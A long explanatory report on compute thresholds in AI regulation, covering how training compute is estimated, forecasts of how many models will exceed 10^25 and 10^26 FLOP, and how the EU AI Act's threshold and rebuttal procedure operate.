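# Fixed and frontier-indexed thresholds in AI regulation

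## What a compute threshold is and why a fixed one captures more models each year

A compute threshold determines which artificial intelligence (AI) models a law covers by how much computation was used to train them. Developers of models above the threshold take on duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or securing it against theft, while developers of models below it have few or none of these duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by twenty-five zeros), and a United States executive order of October 2023 set one at 10^26.

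These thresholds stay fixed until someone amends the law, but AI developers have used several times more computation on their largest models each year and have learned to get more capability from each operation. As they use more computation, more models cross a fixed threshold, although better methods let capable models stay below it. Some researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed thresholds that move with the most advanced models, known as the frontier.

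### Counting the operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers while the model works through a body of data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developer used to train it.

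This total is different from a computer's speed, which engineers quote in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would execute about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips a week. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they reach perhaps 30 to 50 percent of their rated speed, the range that Rahman, Owen and You assumed in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024). At 40 percent, 10,000 A100s would take about three months to execute 10^25 FLOP.

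Someone who knows nothing about the chips can reach the same total from the design of the model. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for them the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database is the source of many public numbers on this subject, gives a figure of 3 × 10^23 in *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Many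 newer models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those the calculation includes only the active parameters.

A developer knows these quantities and can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) marks its estimates "confident" if they should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. The European and American thresholds differ by only a factor of 10, so an outsider often cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on.

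Researchers and legislators also disagree about where training ends. Developers first train a model in one very long run on general data (pre-training), then refine it in smaller runs (post-training), for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent to the total compute, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Other companies may also fine-tune the same model many times, so someone would have to keep remeasuring the total. The preamble of the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. The case for excluding post-training was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Even then, Heim and Koessler estimated that post-training could improve capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, and developers have relied on it much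 more heavily since.

### Why lawmakers count operations at all

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for a model's potential to cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone break into computer networks. Developers can calculate it easily and can estimate it before the model exists. It also correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general.

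Heim and Koessler add three less obvious advantages. A developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model. Companies that rent out computers can check a customer's usage without learning how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without the need for an explicit exemption.

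Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an initial filter, not as a measure of risk. They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to tell the regulator about it and investigate what it can do, and that the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They would allow precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two alternatives. A regulator could limit risk itself, as American aviation rules do when they require that catastrophic failures occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, but estimates of risk from AI are still far too unreliable for that. It could instead limit capabilities, which track risk better than compute does but can't be tested until the model has been built. Of the three,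 compute is the crudest basis for a threshold, but it is the only one available when a training run begins.

Researchers disagree about how crude a measure compute is. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism neglects the modest job that a filter has to do. Their reply is good as long as wrongly flagging a model does little harm. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the line loses some time and money on tests, but a dangerous model that stays below it may not be tested at all, and no later stage of the process can make up for that.

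The link between compute and capability has also weakened since both sides wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI had chosen to do extensive post-training on a smaller model. A law that ranked models by compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

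### Fixed and relative lines

A fixed threshold is set at a stated figure. The law defines a relative threshold by distance from the most advanced models, or by rank among them, so it moves as they advance. Epoch AI's database uses one of each. It labels a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, met both definitions in 2020. A developer that repeated that training run today would again have a large-scale model, but it would be far outside the top ten.

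### The frontier moves away from the line

How fast a fixed threshold falls behind depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI's survey of models up to May 2024 found growth of 4 to 5 times a year, whether it looked at all notable models since 2010, the ten largest at any time, or the biggest models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta separately. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020.

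If a legislature sets its threshold exactly at the frontier and the largest training run grows by a factor *g* each year, the frontier will be ten times the threshold after 1 / log₁₀ *g* years. That is about 17 months for *g* = 5 and 20 months for *g* = 4, which is less time than many laws take to come into force. After three years, the frontier will be between 64 and 125 times the threshold.

Individual models have fit the trend reasonably well. In Epoch AI's survey, growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 puts the largest model at 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The survey estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase over GPT-4 in 28 months, or almost exactly 4 times a year. The rate is much less certain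 over short periods. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the survey's 90 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows because other developers follow the leaders past it. Rahman and colleagues found that once one developer had trained a model at a given scale, further models at that scale arrived at an increasing rate. Falling prices are one reason. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the computing power of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for a training run of a given size cost less than a third as much after three years. Models also never drop out of the count, because the compute used to train a model can't later decrease. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than thirty.

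Many of the newcomers are smaller companies with models well behind the best. The duties burden these companies more, and the regulator has more files to read but learns less from each. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues concluded that thresholds may have to rise if they are to stay focused on the cutting edge. A legislature that instead wants to watch every model above a certain level of danger, however many there are, has no reason to raise its threshold merely because the leading models have advanced.

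### Capability moves below the line

The other movement is harder to see, because the same number of operations comes to produce a more capable model. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. The term is a little misleading, since much of the progress comes from better training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han paired the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data collections of each year, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. They found that six years of better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

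Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling differ widely. The conventional figure, a factor of about 3 a year, comes from a 2024 study whose findings appear in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study covers only pre-training, and its dozens of statistical models produced a wide range of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of catastrophic risk from AI. It includes post-training and fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. The best current overview is probably Epoch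 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of several a year, possibly ten or more, and stresses that all the estimates are highly uncertain.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | about 3× | 25 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 40 to 15 months |
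| Epoch AI, February 2026 | several times, possibly 10× or more | 12 months at 10× |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 10 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A law concerned with who else will soon have today's dangerous capability should use the catch-up rate, including post-training gains, which favours the higher figures. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations, the switch to the transformer (the design behind all the leading language models) and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both produce larger gains in larger training runs. If that is right, a developer with a small budget has gained much less than the usual estimate of 3 times a year. Patel and Han's results fit this. In training runs of only 10^19 FLOP, their two factors multiply to about 44 over six years,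 or less than 2 times a year.

But 10^19 FLOP is far below any legal threshold, and the savings can be large closer to the thresholds. In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. The run took around half of GPT-3's training compute and cost about half a million dollars. A second run used ten times as much compute and produced a model that predicted text better than every open base model then available. By the arithmetic above, that run used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the European threshold.

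Progress also appears to have sped up during 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. More compute and better methods could each produce such a drop. A comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research to efficiency. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the faster fall is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

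According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can be reached with 10^25 about two years later, and after that it appears in models that the law does not cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a fixed threshold must be lowered once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It adds that lowering the threshold may eventually stop working, because no regulator could monitor every training run if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

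### One line, two directions

The growth of training runs is a reason to raise a fixed threshold, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler recognized this in 2024 and declined to say whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. They list other factors that could decide the direction, including evidence that models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, the number of people willing to misuse AI, and how well society can absorb an attack.

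Growth in training compute and algorithmic progress call for opposite changes to a fixed threshold. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the frontier when it passes, and training compute then grows 5-fold a year while algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a conservative 3-fold a year. After three years, the largest model has used 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, so a legislature that wants to cover only the leading models must raise the threshold 125-fold. But the capability that originally worried it now takes only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to reach, so it must lower the threshold 27-fold if it wants to keep covering that capability. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 3,000. If nobody amends the law, the 10^25 threshold covers many models far behind the frontier and misses some that have all the capabilities the drafters feared.

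## Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Two groups of researchers have forecast how many models a fixed threshold would cover. Kumar and Manning's forecast, published in April 2025, runs to the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published in May 2025, runs to 2030. In both forecasts, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows from almost none to dozens within a few years, and Epoch AI's central projection passes 200 by 2030. Both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

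The two forecasts differ more in method than in data. Kumar and Manning start with all the computation used for AI worldwide and divide it up, while Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and works out how many other models come near it.

### Dividing up the world's AI compute

Kumar and Manning estimate each year's count in three steps. First, they project the total compute that all AI work will use. Next, they split this between training and other uses, mainly running finished models for customers (inference). Finally, they divide the training share among models that use different amounts of training compute and count how many exceed the threshold.

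The third step needs two numbers, the largest model share and the allocation gradient. The largest model share is the fraction of the year's training compute that goes into the biggest model. If it is 15 percent, the year's training compute would be enough for 6.7 models of that size. The allocation gradient describes how developers spread compute between large and small models. Kumar and Manning plot the share of training compute used by all models up to a given size against that size, on logarithmic axes, and fit a straight line whose slope is the gradient. A gradient of 1 means that models up to a tenth of the largest model's size together use a tenth of the training compute, and models up to a hundredth of its size use a hundredth. A lower gradient gives smaller models a bigger share, and since each small model uses little compute, a slightly bigger share is enough to train many more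 of them.

Suppose the gradient is exactly 1. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP then use ten times as much compute in total as models between 10^24 and 10^25. But each of them also needs about ten times as much, so the two ranges contain the same number of models. The number of new models above a threshold in a given year comes to

new models above the threshold = (1 / *s*) × ln(*M* / *T*),

where *s* is the largest model share, *M* the training compute of the largest model and *T* the threshold. With a share of 15 percent, there are about 15 models for each factor of ten between the threshold and the largest model. That is close to the number Kumar and Manning expect within a factor of ten of the largest run each year.

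Kumar and Manning let both numbers vary, so the formula is a simplified version of their model, but it shows why the count grows as it does. If the largest training run of 2025 uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest run grows fourfold a year, the formula gives about 10 new models above 10^26 in 2025, 20 in 2026, 29 in 2027 and 38 in 2028, just under 100 in all. Each year it gives 15 more new models above 10^25 than above 10^26. Adding the twenty or so models that had crossed 10^25 before 2025 brings the total above that threshold to about 175 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's own results are similar.

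| Threshold | Models by the end of 2028, median | 90 percent interval | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 | about 175 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 | just under 100 |

Kumar and Manning call this growth superlinear, meaning that each year adds more models than the year before, but it is slower than exponential growth. In the simplified formula, the annual number of new models rises by about nine each year, because the frontier moves away from the threshold by the same factor every year. A regulator that hired a fixed number of extra staff each year could therefore keep up with new models. It would have more trouble if its duties continued for as long as a model stayed in use, because the total number of models grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed.

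Under the formula, a legislature that raised its threshold once, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would exclude about 15 new models a year, however far the frontier has advanced. That is more than half of the new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and less than a third in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the models developers actually released. This tests whether the method distributes compute sensibly across models of different sizes. It can't test much at the legal thresholds, because only a handful of models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023 and none had passed 10^26.

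### Six inputs and three scenarios

Epoch AI calculates the largest training run of each year from the cost of the computers, the computing power that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. In early 2025 the most expensive cluster cost about $3 billion. An Nvidia H100 chip cost between $24,000 and $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking. At $36,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second, they would execute about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The largest actual run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In Epoch AI's central scenario, spending on the cluster roughly triples each year, computing power per dollar grows by 30 percent, and the length of the run grows by about 13 percent. By 2030 a $200 billion cluster would then execute more than 10^29 FLOP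 in a single run.

The other three inputs determine how many models come close to that run's compute. Epoch AI took the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024, expressed each as a fraction of the largest run of its time, and found a fairly stable distribution, with a few models near the top and many far below. It adjusts this distribution so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws as many models from the distribution as it expects developers to release that year and counts those above the threshold.

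Epoch AI varies three of the six inputs between scenarios: spending, the number of models near the frontier and the total number of models.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
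| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their spending, and only one or two companies can afford to stay at the frontier. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and many developers keep up with the leader. Epoch AI based these scenarios partly on judgement. In March 2025 it asked 13 of its staff for forecasts, then chose paths for spending and for the number of models near the frontier that roughly matched the average answer. After calculating how much electricity all the training runs would need, it lowered its spending figures for 2030 by a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. The aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts for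 training alone, as much as the highest published forecast for all AI data centres in 2030. Epoch AI considers this plausible but unlikely.

Spending affects the count less than one might expect. Epoch AI varied each input from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others constant. At first, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends mainly on how many developers are close to the leader. By 2030 that hardly matters, because a 10^26 model will be an average notable model. The total number of models and the distribution of compute across them matter more. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by a factor of two. So a slowdown at the frontier would delay growth in the number of models above a fixed threshold, but the number would keep growing as long as ordinary developers caught up.

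Even in the conservative scenario, the law would cover 61 models by 2030. A higher threshold would delay the growth in the number of covered models. In the median scenario, the first models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030. The first above 10^28 appears in 2028. Epoch AI concludes that governments with a compute threshold will have to either expand their capacity to regulate or let the threshold change with the technology.

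### How far the two forecasts agree

Epoch AI expects faster growth, with 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 in its median scenario, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81. The most likely reason is that the two forecasts distribute models differently. In Epoch AI's historical data, models become much more numerous further below the frontier, so the yearly count jumps once the threshold is far enough below the frontier to include them. Kumar and Manning's method, with a gradient near 1, spreads models more evenly.

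Kumar and Manning limit each year's training runs to a share of all AI compute, whereas Epoch AI checked its totals against electricity supply only afterwards. Epoch AI's median scenario needs about 1 gigawatt for training in 2026, less than a tenth of the capacity AI data centres already had in 2024. By 2030 it needs about 50 gigawatts, roughly half of the capacity Epoch AI expects by then. Training would have to take a much larger share of the world's AI computers just as more people were using AI. More recent figures make this look harder. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of chips it takes must almost double every year. That cannot go on for long, which is a reason to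 prefer Kumar and Manning's lower numbers for the later years.

Epoch AI also tested its forecasting model on past years. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was wrong by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5, which is respectable for a five-year forecast based on data from before GPT-3. But an error of 5 is large at the highest thresholds, which few models had reached. The test also didn't cover the full method, because Epoch AI extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending, chip prices and the length of runs.

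Neither test could show the effect of a change in how developers make better models. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its inputs because it found little evidence on whether better methods lead developers to spend more or less on training. It also left out regulation, so the forecast would be wrong if a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a 10^26 threshold.

### From notable models to regulated ones

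A regulator's count would differ from both forecasts, even if both were perfectly accurate. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost a great deal to train. Nearly every frontier model qualifies, but many smaller ones don't. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. It considered 156 of them notable, and only 84 of those had a specific estimate of training compute. The forecast extrapolates from models like those 84, so it covers about a quarter of the models at that level.

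This undercount is small for a new threshold and grows over time. In the median scenario, the frontier is about a thousand times above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so 10^26 would be roughly as far below the frontier as 10^23 was in 2025. If notable models still make up only a quarter of the models that far below the frontier, the true number above 10^26 would be several times the forecast of 235.

Laws may also differ from Epoch AI in what they count as one model. Epoch AI counts new training runs, so it treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. When Epoch AI made its forecast, few modifications came near that level. Developers have since moved much more of their compute into post-training,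 so a regulator could count several regulated models where Epoch AI counts one.

Other differences reduce the number of models a law covers. Both forecasts count models worldwide, but a law usually applies only to those offered or developed in its territory. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes some from ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu and Saudi Aramco, which may never offer all of them in Europe. It also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI listed it. But the forecasts leave out models that developers keep secret and use only internally, which some laws cover.

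Some laws add a test of the developer's size. Most duties under California's SB 53 apply only if a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP and its developer had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The think tank Brookings estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. Neither forecast of model numbers predicts the number of developers, which may be a better guide to the workload of a regulator that reviews companies' safety procedures. The 33 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them.

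### The count so far

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among a few models that had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, and none that had passed 10^26. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model with an estimate above 10^26. By mid-2025, the list of models above 10^25 had grown to 33, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out 22 more, though they were probably below the threshold.

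Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models, low-precision for fourteen and speculative for ten. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch AI inferred from their performance and their developers' computers that they used more than 10^25 FLOP. The start-up Inflection's description of Inflection-2.5 implies only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI included the model because it assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

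When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute is known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method placed two of the seven published examples on the wrong side of the European threshold. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2 × 10^25 for a member of Meta's Llama 3 family, which took 6.3 × 10^24. Better training methods will tend to cause such overestimates, because developers can now reach a given score with less compute than older models needed.

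There is even less evidence about models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's published estimates put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 above that threshold, and perhaps Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, but it rates that figure as speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26. Brookings wrote that none did and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Brookings was almost certainly wrong, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is more than four times the threshold and is rated high-precision. Still, no one can test the forecasts precisely when careful readers of the same law disagree about whether it covers any existing model.

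Epoch AI's median scenario predicted 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026. The October 2025 figure of "a few" suggests that the real number was lower, closer to the conservative scenario. OpenAI's flagship models may account for part of the gap. Epoch AI's list has a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. If that estimate is about right, neither model exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

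The forecasts assumed larger training runs, which were slow to arrive. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies reportedly found that larger pre-training runs no longer improved their models enough to justify the cost, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 strengthened that view. Epoch AI nevertheless projected that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than GPT-4.5, including experiments. In Kumar and Manning's terms, total compute kept growing but a smaller share went into the final training of large models. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to bigger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training.

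No comparable count exists for 2026. The newest models on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP date from mid-2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although in the median scenario the first models above 10^27 FLOP arrive in 2026. Either developers have fallen behind the trend or they no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell.

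The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that the forecasts for 10^25 FLOP are about right, but that Epoch AI's median forecast of 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is too high. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold of 10^25 within months, and the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model gives about 35 new ones for the whole year. The main evidence against Epoch AI's forecast is Anthropic's disclosure in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Going from 10 models to 30 would have required about 20 new ones in a single year, and Anthropic, one of the three strongest developers, seems to have contributed only a few.

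The true number could still be anywhere from a handful to 30 or more. The leading companies usually keep their training compute secret to protect their competitive position, so most estimates for recent models depend on test scores, hardware and guesswork. Many of the leading models are probably close enough to 10^26 FLOP that an error of a factor of 2 or 3 could put them on the wrong side of it. If outsiders overestimate compute by a factor of 3, as they tend to when methods improve, a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP appears to be above the threshold. If they underestimate it by slightly more than a factor of 3, a model that took 3 × 10^26 appears to be below. Even a complete list of the models released in 2026 would therefore not settle whether the forecast for 10^26 was right, unless their developers also disclosed how much compute they had used.

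## The EU AI Act: a fixed number attached to a moving definition

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for AI models on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider (the company or person that puts it on the EU market under its own name) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act defines systemic-risk models by comparison with the most advanced models, so the set of models covered should change as AI advances. But in practice, providers find out whether they are covered by comparing their training compute with 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that has not changed since the EU's institutions agreed on the law in December 2023.

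### From the definition to the number

Article 3(65) of the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition gives no date or number for this comparison. The Act also doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or whose measurements of their capabilities count. Read strictly, the definition would exclude a model only slightly behind the best ones.

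Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks (standardised tests), or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, these include the model's parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, capabilities and number of users. The annex sets a figure only for reach, presuming a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

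When the Act passed, nobody had settled which tests would establish high-impact capabilities, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say providers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts, because they have to reserve the computers in advance anyway. A notification can therefore arrive months before the model exists. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

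Under Article 52(2), the provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and the guidelines advise supporting this with actual or forecast benchmark scores and details of the model's design and data. The provider may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk even though it has high-impact capabilities. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, since it regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still has.

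The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission considers those arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

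Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under a power granted in the law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The EU can therefore change the threshold much faster than it could pass a new law. However, Article 51(3) contains no formula or deadline, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

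It also leaves unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Its two examples of relevant developments are better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler suspect that hardware was included because of a misunderstanding, since a more efficient chip doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. It only lets more developers afford the training, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The stated aim of reflecting the state of the art is also a reason to raise it.

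### Does the class really move?

Heim and Koessler argue that Article 3(64) refers to the models at or above the frontier at any given time. If the drafters had meant the frontier on a particular date, such as the day the Act entered into force, legal certainty would have required them to name that date. On this reading, the Commission has to update the 10^25 FLOP threshold as the frontier moves. The threshold and the definition roughly agreed in mid-2024, when Heim and Koessler put frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the frontier includes every model within a factor of ten of that, it now begins at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

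The European Commission reads the definition the same way. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a model is in the class if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so Heim and Koessler's reading is fairly safe for now.

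It is much less clear that the procedure lets models leave the class. Take a model released in 2024 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4. It was at the frontier then but is far behind now. Because it was on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If this grace period covers the duty to notify, as the wording suggests, the provider could notify in 2027 and attach a rebuttal. The Commission would then compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and should easily find the three-year-old model less capable.

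A model released a little later could fare worse. Suppose another company released a frontier model in September 2025 and notified the Commission promptly. It had no good argument for a rebuttal then, because its model was among the most advanced. By 2027 it would have one, but Article 52(2) provides only for arguments submitted with the notification. Article 52(5) lets a provider request a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, but the guidelines apply this only to models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A model that entered the class by crossing the compute threshold therefore has no express way out.

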